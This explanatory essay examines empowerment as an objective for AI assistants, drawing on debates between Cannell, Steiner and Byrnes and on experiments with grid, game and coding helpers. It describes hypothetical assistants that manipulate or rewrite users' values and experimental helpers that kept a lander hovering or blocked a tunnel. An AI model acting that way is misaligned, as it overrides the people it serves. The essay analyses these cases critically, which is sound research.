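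A study that measured s would ask people in their early twenties, before they took a lucrative first job, what they eventually wanted to do, then follow up ten years later. Neither Desai's essay nor the 80,000 Hours update reports such a study. The study would count how many people had left for the work they planned. It would also ask those who stayed whether they still wanted to do that work and whether they could have afforded to leave, because some would have changed their minds. It would need a comparison group who had pursued their goal directly, since many music schools fail too, and the certainty in Ana's example is optimistic.

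Until there are good figures for s, an assistant can at least check whether its advice depends on it. Suppose the other numbers in the example stay the same. If the assistant thinks Ana is 30% likely to want the school, it should prefer law even if the detour would make the school impossible. If it thinks she is 90% likely to want the school, law is better only if s is above 0.93, which would require almost everyone to come back and almost every chapel to be available. At 60%, law is better only if s is above 0.6, so it matters a great deal whether the chapel's owner plans to sell.

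## Does the conflict disappear over a long enough horizon?

Jacob Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that over a long enough period, serving a person's values and increasing her power are nearly the same. Ana could lose her music school by spending ten years in law, but Cannell has a longer period in mind.

### Why patience might make everyone's plans alike

Cannell's argument, in the essay and the discussion beneath it, runs roughly as follows:

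1. We can describe a person's values as a score for each state of the world, added up over time with a discount factor.
2. As the discount factor nears 1, the best plans for almost any such values converge on gaining power.
3. Maximizing a person's empowerment therefore leads to nearly the same actions as maximizing her long-term values.
4. The two differ only over short-term wants, such as an expensive meal, and an assistant can learn those fairly easily.
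5. An assistant that combines empowerment with a model of short-term wants needs no model of her long-term values.

Cannell calls the shared plan a "convergent golden path". He grants that some values, such as wanting to die, don't lead to it, but he thinks ordinary human patience is at least partly in the range where the argument works.

His best reason for leaving long-term values out is that they are hard to predict. People's values change, so a model of them becomes less accurate the further ahead it looks. For the far future, an honest assistant would have to treat a very wide range of values as possible, and he argues that maximizing empowerment amounts to serving that whole range. This is a good reason to teach a small child to read before anyone knows what she'll want to read about, but a weaker reason to ignore what an adult wants. An assistant that always looks forty years ahead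 will always find the person's future values hard to predict, so it could use that uncertainty indefinitely as a reason not to learn what they value.

Plans may also converge only partly. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the work on POWER, analyses a grid world with eleven squares, one of which is a dead end. If the rewards are independent and the agent is patient, avoiding the dead end is best for ten elevenths of reward functions, but the plans that avoid it settle in ten different squares.

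That disagreement matters more to patient people. If everybody's best plan is the same for the first ten years and different afterwards, those ten years carry 65% of the total weight with a discount factor of 0.9 a year, 10% with 0.99, and 1% with 0.999. For a very patient person, then, almost all the weight falls on the years when her best plan differs from everyone else's.

A defender of Cannell could reply that patient people also stay on the shared path longer. Economists have worked out when this is true.

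### The turnpike theorem

In 1958, the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow compared long-range economic plans to journeys on a turnpike, an American toll motorway. Suppose a planner has a fixed number of years to build as many ships and mills as possible, with two ships for every mill. Some mix of capital goods grows fastest, and it may contain far more steelworks than ships. If the plan is long enough, the planner does best by moving the economy close to that mix, keeping it there for most of the time, and switching to ships and mills near the end. A planner who wanted only mills would do almost the same until it was time to switch.

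*Optimal Growth*, on the HET Website, explains the comparison using a driver who joins the motorway soon after setting out and leaves it close to the destination, even if a country road would be more direct.

Savings can work in the same way. Suppose two people have £10,000 each, and one wants a boatyard while the other wants an observatory. If they buy materials straight away, the materials gain 2% a year in value. A general investment fund gains 5% a year, but joining and leaving it each cost a tenth of the money. After five years, the materials are worth £11,041 and the fund leaves £10,338, so buying materials is better. After thirty years, the materials are worth £18,114 and the fund leaves £35,008, so both people should use the fund. Until they sell, nobody could tell from their accounts which of them wanted the boatyard.

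McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, proved theorems of this kind using the value loss method. In each period that an economy spends far from the fast route, it loses at least a certain amount of value compared with staying on the route. On the best path, these losses can't add up to more than the value lost by joining and leaving the route, so the time spent away from it is limited, however long the plan is. McKenzie's model allows conditions to change over time but leaves out uncertainty.

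The theorem supports a good part of Cannell's argument. People with different aims can have the same best plan for most of a long period, and Turner and colleagues mention turnpike theory as studying an idea similar to theirs. But the economists' planners always have something to save for. In the version HET Website describes, the planner adds up people's satisfaction from what they consume each year and must reach a given stock of capital by the end. Any capital beyond that is wasted, because people could have consumed more along the way.

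Khan and Piazza (2012), in *Turnpike theory*, distinguish this classical result about plans with a last year from later results about plans that go on forever. If a plan has no last year, the economy may never leave the motorway, but its people still consume something every year, and that consumption is the reason for being on the motorway.

### A road with no exit

An empowerment objective includes neither a final goal nor enjoyment along the way. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, raised this problem in a comment on Cannell's essay. He wrote that an AI that aims only to make him powerful would ignore what he might want to use the power for. It would even oppose his using it, because he might end up with less.

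Suppose Marek has forty years to live and enough savings to take up any one of eight ways of life with certainty. He wants only to run a boatyard, but building it would use up his savings and rule out the other seven. On the plain goal count, he scores 3 bits each year he keeps his savings and 0 each year after he commits, because only one way of life is left. Over the forty years, his total is 120 bits if he never builds the yard and 0 if he builds it immediately.

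If Marek only cares about having a finished yard at the end, and building it takes five years, he has the same kind of plan as the economists' planner and should save until the last five years.

| Years Marek has | Years of saving before he starts to build | Total score if he builds in the last five years | Total score if he never builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| 40 | 35 | 105 | 120 |
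| 80 | 75 | 225 | 240 |

Marek and the assistant agree for half of a ten-year period and 94% of an eighty-year one, as we would expect from the turnpike theorem. But in both cases they disagree about the five years in which he gets what he was saving for. Letting him build loses 15 points in every row, so the assistant doesn't recommend it at any horizon.

If Marek wants to run the yard for as long as possible, a longer horizon makes the disagreement worse. Suppose each year of saving improves every later year at the yard by the same amount. Marek then does best by saving for half of his remaining time, or 20 years out of 40 and 40 out of 80. The assistant would have him save the whole time.

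Removing the end date doesn't help either. If Marek wants the largest possible boatyard by a certain date, he should invest first and build last, and the later the date, the later he should build. If there is no such date and the money keeps growing, he always has a reason to wait another year, so he never builds. As the period gets longer, the best plan therefore becomes more like never building, which is the worst plan he could follow. Cannell's argument is about how similar the plans become, which doesn't tell us whether Marek ever gets his boatyard.

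Turner and colleagues prove a related result that, in the limit of complete patience, an agent's POWER can never rise as it moves through the world. POWER then already counts everything the agent could reach later at full value, so reaching it adds nothing. An assistant that used this measure would have no reason to make Marek save, since the money he could earn would already count. It could only try to stop him from doing things that lose him options, such as settling down.

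The same paper describes an agent that does benefit from accumulating power. It occasionally receives a task drawn at random from a known set, and it has as much time as it needs between tasks. During this "downtime", its best plan is to go to the state from which it could do best on average, then use that position when the next task arrives. An empowerment assistant treats a person as if she were always between tasks, even when she has known for years what her task is.

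An assistant that could predict Marek's choices might go beyond advising him to wait and make the boatyard impossible. He would then have seven ends left and a score of 2.81 bits. If he wanted none of the seven enough to spend his savings on them, he would keep that score every year, whereas it would soon drop to zero if the boatyard stayed available. Because the assistant adds up future scores, it would gain far more by keeping him uncommitted than the 0.19 bits a year it would lose by closing off the one thing he wants.

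Most real commitments rule out fewer options than this one. If running the yard let Marek move on later to any of three other ways of life, his score would fall from 3 bits to 2, and the assistant's objection would be weaker. The assistant would also recommend spending money on something that opened more ends than it closed, such as a van. But it would never recommend spending that lowered his score just because that was what he had saved the money for.

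### Can the assistant allow for spending?

Cannell concedes that taking a long view favours saving and investing over spending, and that an assistant devoted purely to empowerment would always choose long-term power over a short-term pleasure. But he thinks much of what looks like using up power converts it from one kind into another. Money spent on an evening with friends brings social power, and a trip in a deep-sea submarine brings knowledge and a good story. His example of spending that brings no such return is an expensive meal eaten alone at home.

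He is right about a lot of everyday spending, and an assistant that saw it this way wouldn't keep people from going to the pub. But it would value an evening only for what it let the person do later. It would rank a dull dinner with a well-connected stranger above a last visit to a dying friend, because the friend won't be able to help them in future. Another commenter on the essay mentions environmentalists who tie themselves to a tree. Their protest may win them friends and influence, but part of its point is that they give up the freedom to walk away.

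For wants that conversion can't explain, Cannell proposes adding a learned model of people's short-term values. This would account for the meal but not the boatyard, which Marek may want to run for thirty years. His wish is one of the long-term values that the argument was supposed to let the assistant ignore, and an assistant that learned it would be inferring goals again.

Even if the assistant did learn it, the two parts of its objective would need weights. Suppose a year at the boatyard is worth 1 point, a year of waiting is worth nothing in itself, and each bit of empowerment is worth a quarter of a point a year. With eight ends open, Marek has three bits of empowerment, so waiting is worth 0.75 points a year and the assistant recommends building the yard. If he became rich enough to have 64 ends open, or six bits, waiting would be worth 1.5 points a year and the assistant would advise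 against building it, more strongly the richer he got. A smaller weight on empowerment only raises the level of wealth at which this happens, because the logarithm of the number of open ends has no upper limit.

Cannell gives a different answer, using the example of a simulated lunar lander. The pilot wanted to land, but an assistant that gave too much weight to empowerment kept the lander hovering. Cannell argues that the game was too short. If fuel were limited, a crash meant death, and the crew could live for years after landing, landing safely would be the most empowering plan. He is right, because landing would then lead to more options than hovering. But his argument doesn't help somebody like Marek, for whom landing is the whole purpose of the flight.

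He also argues that an assistant that truly sought a person's empowerment would give her power over the assistant itself. This would be a real safeguard, since she could tell it to stop interfering, but its advice would still be slanted. An assistant can have a reason to keep Marek able to build a boatyard and still have a reason to discourage him from building it. When it forecasts the boat market, he may have no way of knowing that it has a reason to discourage him.

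### Would the assistant gain from changing what people want?

Steiner thinks an empowerment-maximizing AI would go further and try to change his values. He compares values that develop over time to water running downhill, some of which ends up in the neighbourhood pond and some in a river that flows to the ocean. He objects to the ocean because too many rivers lead to it, and "being in the ocean means forgetting where you started". The AI would do best if it could persuade him, or rewrite him, to want power as an end in itself. It would do the same to a sadist, and the two would end up alike.

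Replacing one goal with another leaves the goal count unchanged that day, but it can change a person's later scores because his goals affect what he does next. If Marek wants a boatyard, he will build one and his score will drop to 0. If he comes to love financial security for its own sake, he will keep his savings and go on scoring 3 bits a year. Over forty years, an assistant that could foresee both outcomes could gain up to 120 points by changing his mind.

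The strength of this pressure depends on the system's design. Heitzig and Potham's system doesn't estimate anyone's actual goals, so it couldn't calculate what it would gain from changing Marek's, which is a point in its favour. A system that learns by trial and error might learn to change people's goals without calculating the gain. If its designers rewarded it whenever users had more savings a year later, training would favour advice that made people fonder of saving. This is an inference from the objective, and Steiner's comment includes no experiment that shows it happening.

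Cannell replies that Steiner has the picture backwards. He writes that the future branches, like a growing tree or water flowing away from the ocean, and that the path to power is different for each person. But a farmer and a singer can gain power in very different ways and still have an assistant that opposes using it up, because different paths to power don't give either of them a goal beyond it.

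Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked in the same discussion how the formula would distinguish two plans. In the first, the AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday, to use for the rest of her life. In the second, it spends Monday brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, and from Tuesday onward she is better at gathering resources herself. The first plan is good and the second is terrible, but both leave her with more power.

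Cannell answers that an AI more capable than any human would create wealth more effectively by itself than by turning a person into someone who could. That may well be true, but it doesn't address what the person does with the wealth afterwards. If the AI gives her a fortune and she gives it all away, she loses the power it gave her, and making her less generous would have prevented that. The answer also doesn't apply to an assistant that can only talk, because it can't build factories for its users and can raise their scores only by changing what they do. Cannell himself writes that using "clever words" to influence people towards greater empowerment looks like an easy early step.

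He relies mainly on identity to keep the assistant from remaking people. To measure Marek's empowerment in 2050, the assistant has to find Marek in its forecast for that year, so it can't replace him with somebody else. One objection, in a follow-up under Steiner's comment, is that the assistant would still look for the most powerful being that counted as Marek, whatever Marek had originally wanted.

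That objection seems right, because any test of identity must allow for ordinary change. People give up ambitions, find religion or lose interest in boats, and they remain the same people. A test loose enough to allow this would also allow an assistant to talk Marek out of his boatyard. A stricter test might require that he keep his deepest wishes unless he changes them on his own, but the assistant would then have to know those wishes, which the design was meant to make unnecessary.

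Cannell concedes that the assistant may have an incentive to change how much people discount the future, until their patience matches its own. He considers this minor compared with turning someone into a different kind of being, but it could be decisive for Marek. If he learned to give every future year the same weight as this one, and his investments kept growing, he might never see a good reason to stop saving, even though he would still say he wanted a boatyard.

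In another objection, Byrnes argues that people are born wanting fun and status because these tended to give their ancestors power. He rejects the alternative, that people are born wanting power and then discover that fun and status are useful for getting it, since children do things for fun long before they could know that it will make them more capable. Cannell mostly agrees, though he suspects that people learn to value money partly because they grasp what it can do.

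On this explanation, people want fun for its own sake, and its evolutionary origin gives them no reason to trade it for power. A man may love dancing because it helped his ancestors find mates, but that gives him no reason to stop when he gets married. An assistant that valued dancing only for adding to his power would encourage him to stop as soon as something else added more. Cannell expects much of fun to survive because it does add to power. That may be true of chess and team sports, but it seems doubtful for lying on a beach.

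Cannell also writes that the values furthest from empowerment, which he thinks mostly concern sex, are the ones most likely to change anyway. Byrnes answers that these same values determine what kind of future people will use their power to make. In the turnpike theorem's terms, they are the destination. Because his values may change, Marek should certainly ask himself at fifty whether he still wants the boatyard before he stops building up power, but that possibility gives him no reason to keep building it up forever.

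### Death, discounting and ends that expire

Marek can't enjoy his money after he dies, so he has a reason to spend it and should leave the motorway while he still has time to reach the boatyard. The assistant has no such reason to want him to spend it, because his empowerment score will be zero after his death whether or not he has spent his savings. Even if it knew he would die on Friday, it would still prefer him to have all his options open on Thursday.

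Cannell acknowledges that mortality limits how patient people can sensibly be, but he expects advanced technology to remove that limit by copying minds onto computers. He also thinks that people who could foresee more would discount the future less, because discounting comes from uncertainty. Uncertainty explains some discounting, but a man who wants to build boats while he can still lift the timber would have reason to start soon even if he could foresee his future perfectly. And if he lived forever, he could always gain by waiting another year, so he might never build them.

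Cannell's suggestion that an AI might empower humanity in general would change the calculation more. When Marek buys timber, his money goes to the timber merchant, who can now do more. An assistant that counted the empowerment of both would treat only the used-up timber and Marek's working years as losses. It would discourage spending much less than one that served Marek alone, although it would still favor using the timber wherever it opened the most options.

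He also suggests setting the assistant's discount factor to match human impatience. This would reduce the pressure to save, because being rich in twenty years would count for little. But the assistant would still choose waiting over committing, however impatient it was. If waiting yields 3 bits a year indefinitely, the discounted total is 3/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The total is 300 when γ is 0.99, 30 when it is 0.9 and 6 when it is 0.5, while committing at once scores 0 in every case.

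Another commenter saw a similar problem with a fixed cut-off date. If the date is too near, the assistant ignores everything that takes time, and if it is too far away, the assistant never lets people spend their money. Marek's numbers suggest that a well-chosen date wouldn't solve the problem either, since his score drops as soon as he commits, whatever the cut-off date.

If ends expire, waiting scores lower, but the assistant would still recommend it. Suppose that one of Marek's eight ends disappears every five years because of a retirement, an age limit or a bad back. His score falls from 3 bits to 2.81, then 2.58, and so on until one end is left after 35 years. Waiting still scores a total of about 76 points, compared with 0 for committing at the start. The assistant would tell him to wait until only one end remained, and taking that end would then score the same as not taking it. If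 the ends disappear in random order, there is a one in eight chance that the last one is the boatyard.

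## What have empowerment-based assistants done in experiments?

Marek and his assistant are imaginary, but researchers have built assistants with this kind of objective for much more limited settings, such as grids of squares, video games and a code editor. The systems from 2020 to 2024 are early prototypes, and most helped simulated people. Many of the tests went well, but in two the assistant kept the person from getting what they wanted.

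### Helping somebody whose goal is unknown

In the simplest test, by Du and colleagues, heavy blocks hem in a simulated person on a grid. The person heads straight for a goal square and can't move the blocks, but a helper can push any of them onto a free neighbouring square. The helper knows where the person and the blocks are, but not which square is the goal. It scores a position by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves, counting the different arrangements of person and blocks that result, and taking the logarithm of that count.

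Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and compared this helper with others that tried to infer the goal from the person's moves. These are the results when the person started in the centre of the grid with a block on each side.

| Helper | Trials in which the person reached the goal | Average steps in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
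| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Helper that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The averages leave out failed trials, which makes the helpers that often failed look better than they were. The fairest comparison is between the two methods that always succeeded without being told the goal. When the right goal was on a short list, the person needed nearly twice as many steps with the helper that ignored the list as with the one that used it. The gap was smaller when the person started in a corner behind two blocks, with 5.24 steps for the helper that ignored the list and 4.35 for the other.

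Moving a block in this world opens routes to many squares and rarely closes any, so an action that increases the number of reachable squares usually helps with every goal. Ana's choice between law and the music school is different, because opening some routes can close others.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, tested helpers in two busier games. They rewarded each helper for the "choice" open to another agent, the leader, and measured choice by how unpredictable the leader's next move was. In one game, the leader could pick an apple only if a partner stood on another side of it. The helper learned to stand there, and the leader did about as well as with a helper trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield a fleeing leader from its pursuers and did better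 than helpers trained on the leader's reward.

Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because choice gives the helpers feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changes mainly when somebody catches the leader. That is a practical advantage of empowerment, separate from whether it is the right aim. But like effective empowerment, this measure is almost zero for a leader that knows exactly where it wants to go.

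*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* next used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. A simulated cook, trained by imitation, prepared the dishes while a helper moved ingredients and plates. The helper's objective was effective empowerment, which depends on what the cook actually does. To estimate it, Myers and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the future state of the kitchen with and without the cook's current action as an input. If including the action makes the prediction much better, the action has a lot of influence.

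| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The figures are average game rewards. The new method scored highest in all three kitchens. However, a helper that moved at random did as well as reward inference in two of them and far better in the third, so beating reward inference is weak evidence for the new method. The new method scored 21% to 40% higher than the random helper.

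In one round, the helper waited for the cook to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full and filling it might have produced a soup sooner. An objective based on what a person actually does can therefore lead a helper to follow that person's lead, at least when the person's next steps are visible.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the method on real people. They also couldn't use Overcooked to test their warning about families deciding to have children, because making a dish in the game doesn't close off as many options as having a child does.

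### A copilot that wouldn't land

Du and colleagues tested real people with a game called Lunar Lander. The player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, which most people find very hard. A software copilot shares the controls and overrides the player only when it rates the player's input as clearly worse than its own best action.

The study compared two copilots. During training, both earned a reward for landing at the flags, though neither could observe where the flags were. One also earned a small empowerment bonus. Computing the actual channel capacity would have been too slow, so the software used a rough substitute: it simulated ten random flights from the craft's current position and measured how widely their end points were spread.

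In tests with simulated pilots, the empowerment bonus helped most when a pilot pressed the wrong control 30% of the time. This pilot landed 11.6% of flights alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the copilot that had the bonus. The bonus made almost no difference to a pilot that kept repeating its last action, which landed about 38% of flights with either copilot.

Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the two differed. They landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one with the bonus, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their own control higher on average too, but that difference was no longer significant once Du and colleagues corrected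 for the number of questions. Players' comments suggested that the copilot steadied the craft but took away some of their sideways control.

The more weight the bonus had, the more the copilot concentrated on keeping the craft stable, and too much weight produced the hovering that Cannell discusses. Du and colleagues don't report how often this happened or at what weight it began.

A commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* cites the hovering as evidence that empowerment isn't safe to maximize. Cannell replies that the hovering only shows that a parameter was badly chosen, since the copilot helped with some settings and not with others, as is true of nearly every machine learning system. The commenter isn't persuaded, because if empowerment were a safe target, pursuing it harder shouldn't stop people from doing what they want.

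Cannell is right that the parameter matters. But Du and colleagues found a good value by trying weights from 0.00001 to 10 and seeing which produced the most landings. They were able to do this because they could run hundreds of flights and knew the pilots wanted to land. Someone tuning a career adviser this way would have to know what its users wanted and then wait decades to count how many got it.

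Cannell's other reply, that the game was too short, is only partly right. A longer game would favour landing only if landing led to further options, as in the version he imagines, and he reports no experiment with such a game. Otherwise, extra time makes hovering more attractive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that landing earns 100 points and ends the game, while hovering earns 50 units of empowerment a step for up to 1,000 steps. Hovering to the end earns 50,000 units, so it beats landing if each unit is worth more than 0.002 points. If the game lasted twice as long, that threshold would fall to 0.001 points.

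The commenter has the stronger argument. A copilot that weights landing heavily and empowerment lightly is useful, but someone has to specify landing as a goal.

### A helper that blocked the tunnel

One of Franzmeyer and colleagues' grids is closer to Ana's situation. The leader's only goal is to get an apple at the end of a narrow tunnel. It can do this without help, so the helper only has to stay out of the way.

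The helper in this test scored the leader's position by the variety of squares the leader might be in after a certain number of steps. A tunnel scores badly because the leader can reach few squares from inside it. When the helper looked only a short way ahead, it stood at the entrance and kept the leader out. It had no information about the apple, and its objective favored keeping the leader out of a dead end. With a longer look-ahead, it moved to a distant square and left the tunnel clear.

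These outcomes didn't vary between runs. They depended on two settings that are easy to confuse. The look-ahead is the number of steps over which the helper counts the leader's options. The discount factor sets how much weight the helper gives to the leader's options later on. The helper that blocked the tunnel had a high discount factor but a short look-ahead, so it stayed there to give the leader a few more nearby squares at many future moments.

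The longer look-ahead probably worked because the grid is small. The longest one tested was 12 steps, which is effectively unlimited in this grid. In that many steps, a leader at the end of the tunnel can walk back out to the rest of the grid, so it loses hardly any options by entering. But if the entrance is blocked, the leader can't reach the tunnel's squares. This explanation is an inference from how the measure works, and it applies only because the leader can come back. If a door locked behind anyone who entered, the leader would lose all the other squares for good, and a longer look-ahead would include more of that loss. Running a music school falls between these two cases because it is only partly reversible.

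Franzmeyer and colleagues tried a second task, in which the leader could reach the apple only while the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. A long look-ahead with a high discount factor again produced the right behaviour. They also ran Du and colleagues' method on both grids with every look-ahead from 1 to 12 steps. It opened the door only at 2 to 5 steps and blocked the tunnel at 3 or more, so only a look-ahead of 2 steps passed both tests. They suspect that the method's practical approximation mixed some of the helper's own empowerment with the leader's.

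Looking further ahead therefore doesn't reliably fix the problem. In this small world, it fixed one method and made another worse, and in both cases the researchers could tell which setting was right only because they knew where the apple was.

An assistant can also disempower people it isn't trying to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* adds a bystander to the grid and trains an assistant to raise only its own user's effective empowerment. The study then compares the bystander's empowerment with its level beside a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same layout. This is encouraging for designers because it suggests that cramped layouts aren't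 the only cause of the harm.

These bystanders were simulated and followed fixed habits, so they couldn't complain or retaliate as real colleagues would. The result still matters for goods like status, which one person often gains at another's expense. The harm could also be deliberate. Myers and colleagues mention that reversing a sign in their objective would produce an assistant that minimizes somebody's empowerment, and they imagine people using it to handicap political opponents.

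### Completing only what is predictable

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Evan Ellis and colleagues, 2025; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) applies the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. The programmer can accept or reject each suggestion. Such tools often annoy programmers by starting well and then writing too much, making decisions the programmer would have made differently.

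The method, called Empower, trains the assistant to stop before those decisions. It works as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable each successive piece of the remaining text is, given what comes before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, piece by piece, until the product falls below a chosen threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write the text up to that point and then stop.

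Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.96, 0.9 and 0.5. The running products are 0.98, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Predictability matters for empowerment because predictable text carries little information. If anybody would type the same closing bracket, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence over the finished program. Ellis and colleagues show that the unpredictability of a person's next piece of text sets an upper limit on its effective empowerment. Predictable text therefore gives a person little influence, but unpredictable text may give them little too. It may be hard to predict whether a programmer will call a variable "total" or "sum", even if the choice makes no difference to what the program does. The method would still leave that choice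 to the programmer, much as channel capacity counts lamps in a cellar in full.

In simulated tests, Google's Gemma 3 language model played the programmer and a smaller model assisted it on 554 competition problems. Ellis and colleagues report that Empower raised the share of problems solved by 192% on average compared with a baseline trained on completions chosen without regard to predictability. Gemma 3 also wrote the training programs, which may have made its text easier to predict. However, Empower also led to more solved problems than the baselines when a different model, Llama 3.3, played the programmer.

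Eighteen people then each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant came first. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same underlying model without that training, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
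| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 people, 14 (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other assistant. If people had no preference, a majority at least that large for Empower would occur about 1.5% of the time. Eleven people (61%) found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

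People rejected more than 90% of the suggestions from each assistant. Multiplying the averages suggests that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, yet people preferred Empower. This fits Ellis and colleagues' explanation that people like an assistant that completes the obvious parts and leaves the decisions to them. But the study can't separate that from a simpler explanation, that people dislike being interrupted by long suggestions. In simulated tests, Empower beat assistants trained to make short completions of fixed length, but no person in the study tried those assistants.

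The threshold was about 0.8 in the simulated tests, so the assistant learned to complete only text that was very likely. The version people used had a threshold of one sixteenth (about 0.06). In the example above, it would have kept writing past the piece with a probability of 0.5, so the assistant that people preferred did make some guesses on the programmer's behalf.

This method leaves decisions to the user and doesn't push them to acquire anything. Ellis and colleagues expect that it could extend to writing, navigating an application, and assistants that automatically take actions the user would predictably have taken.

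If most students with Ana's marks go on to study law, a language model might rate a law application as the predictable next step, and an assistant trained with Empower would start filling it in. It would push her along the usual path whether or not that path led to money. This is an inference, since the paper tests only code. Two assistants described as empowering could therefore push a person in different directions, because the goal count favours choices that keep many goals open, while Empower favours what people usually do next.

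### Has anyone tested money or careers?

None of these studies tests a life choice involving lasting resources. In the coding study, a session with an assistant lasted 15 minutes, and the only thing a person could build up was a program. The mathematical argument behind Empower also uses a discount factor of zero, so only the influence of the next action counts. A degree that increased a person's influence only after four years would have no value under this objective. If an assistant with this objective doesn't promote degrees, that isn't evidence about whether one that plans over decades would.

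The closest thing to a test with money is a small game in the appendix to Franzmeyer and colleagues' paper. A helper receives one unit each of three resources at every step and hands them out to two consumers. One consumer uses only the first and second, and the other only the second and third. The helper isn't given this information, and its objective is to increase the consumers' choice. When it handed out resources at random, consumers failed to get what they tried to get 34% of the time. With the choice objective, they failed 7% to 8% of the time, about the same as when the helper was trained with the consumers' actual preferences.

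The helper did this without a model of anyone's goals because it measured choice by what the consumers did. A resource that someone never uses adds nothing to the variety of their behaviour, so the helper had no reason to supply it. An assistant built on the same principle might learn not to push money on a monk. It would also place no value on options he had never tried, which is a drawback if he is unhappy in the monastery.

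But nobody in this game can save, because each consumer can hold only one unit of each resource at a time. So the helper never has to choose between letting a consumer spend and making them richer, which is the choice Marek and his assistant disagreed about.

A better test could use a simulated town where money lasts from year to year, training takes time, and some commitments are permanent. Each resident would have a goal that the assistant couldn't observe. Researchers could count how many residents reached their goals with an empowerment assistant, with an assistant that asked what they wanted, and with no assistant. They could then repeat the test with different horizons. If the argument about Marek is right, residents with the empowerment assistant would finish with the most savings but be the least likely to own a boatyard.

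## Do today's chatbots steer users this way?

No AI company appears to have described training a commercial chatbot to maximize channel capacity, the goal count or effective empowerment. The nearest published example is Empower, the research method for completing code. If a chatbot told Ana to study law, that wouldn't show it was trying to raise her score on any of these measures.

Chatbots could still favour money and prestige for other reasons. They learn from human writing, which includes plenty of career advice in favour of a good degree and a steady salary. Companies then train them on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may like advice that sounds prudent. The wording of users' questions can also favour one option. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) lists several career questions, including whether a sharp graduate should choose a research professorship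 or "a lucrative engineering job". In another, the user is excited by a research post but calls a job at a big technology company "the sensible choice". A chatbot that recommends the company job may only be agreeing with the user.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI uses "empower" more loosely than the researchers do. Its Model Spec is a public document about how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists deploying models that "empower developers and users" among OpenAI's goals, but explains that these goals aren't direct instructions to the models. Benefiting humanity, for instance, is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI wants its models to follow the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and cites respect for human autonomy as a reason.

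OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, is more relevant to Ana's situation. It says models should "empower users to make their own best decisions", which involves working to understand their goals and not steering them with an agenda. This is nearly the opposite of the formal objective, which leaves out a person's actual goals. A model that followed this guidance would ask Ana about the school before comparing it with law.

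Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls protecting users' wellbeing a "core priority". Wellbeing also differs from empowerment, since a farmer with few options may still be content. But these are all statements of intent, and a model trained with them in mind can still give slanted advice.

### What chatbots choose in career dilemmas

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, came closest to measuring whether chatbots steer users toward money, credentials and status. They gave three models 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit advice forums, including 1,760 from a careers forum. Each dilemma had two options, and the model could answer only "Option 1" or "Option 2". Separately, GPT-4o labelled each option with the value that seemed to motivate it, and the researchers grouped these labels under growth, achievement, security and connection.

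They then calculated a winning rate for each value, which is how often a model chose the option with that value over an option with a different one, averaged across the three alternatives. A model with no preferences would have a winning rate of 50% for every value. The table shows the differences between winning rates in the career dilemmas, in percentage points.

| Difference in winning rate | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
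|---|---|---|---|
| Growth above connection | 18.1 | 20.5 | 23.9 |
| Growth above security | 13.4 | 15.0 | 17.6 |
| Growth above achievement | 8.1 | 4.7 (could be chance) | 9.5 |
| Achievement above security | 5.3 (could be chance) | 10.3 | 8.1 |

Growth came first, which Chen and colleagues define as autonomy, novelty and personal development. If these models were drawn to money and status, we might expect achievement or security to come first instead. Growth could favour either of Ana's options, since taking over the school would put independence ahead of a safe profession, and studying law would take her somewhere new. Money doesn't have its own category, and a higher salary might count as security for one person and achievement for another.

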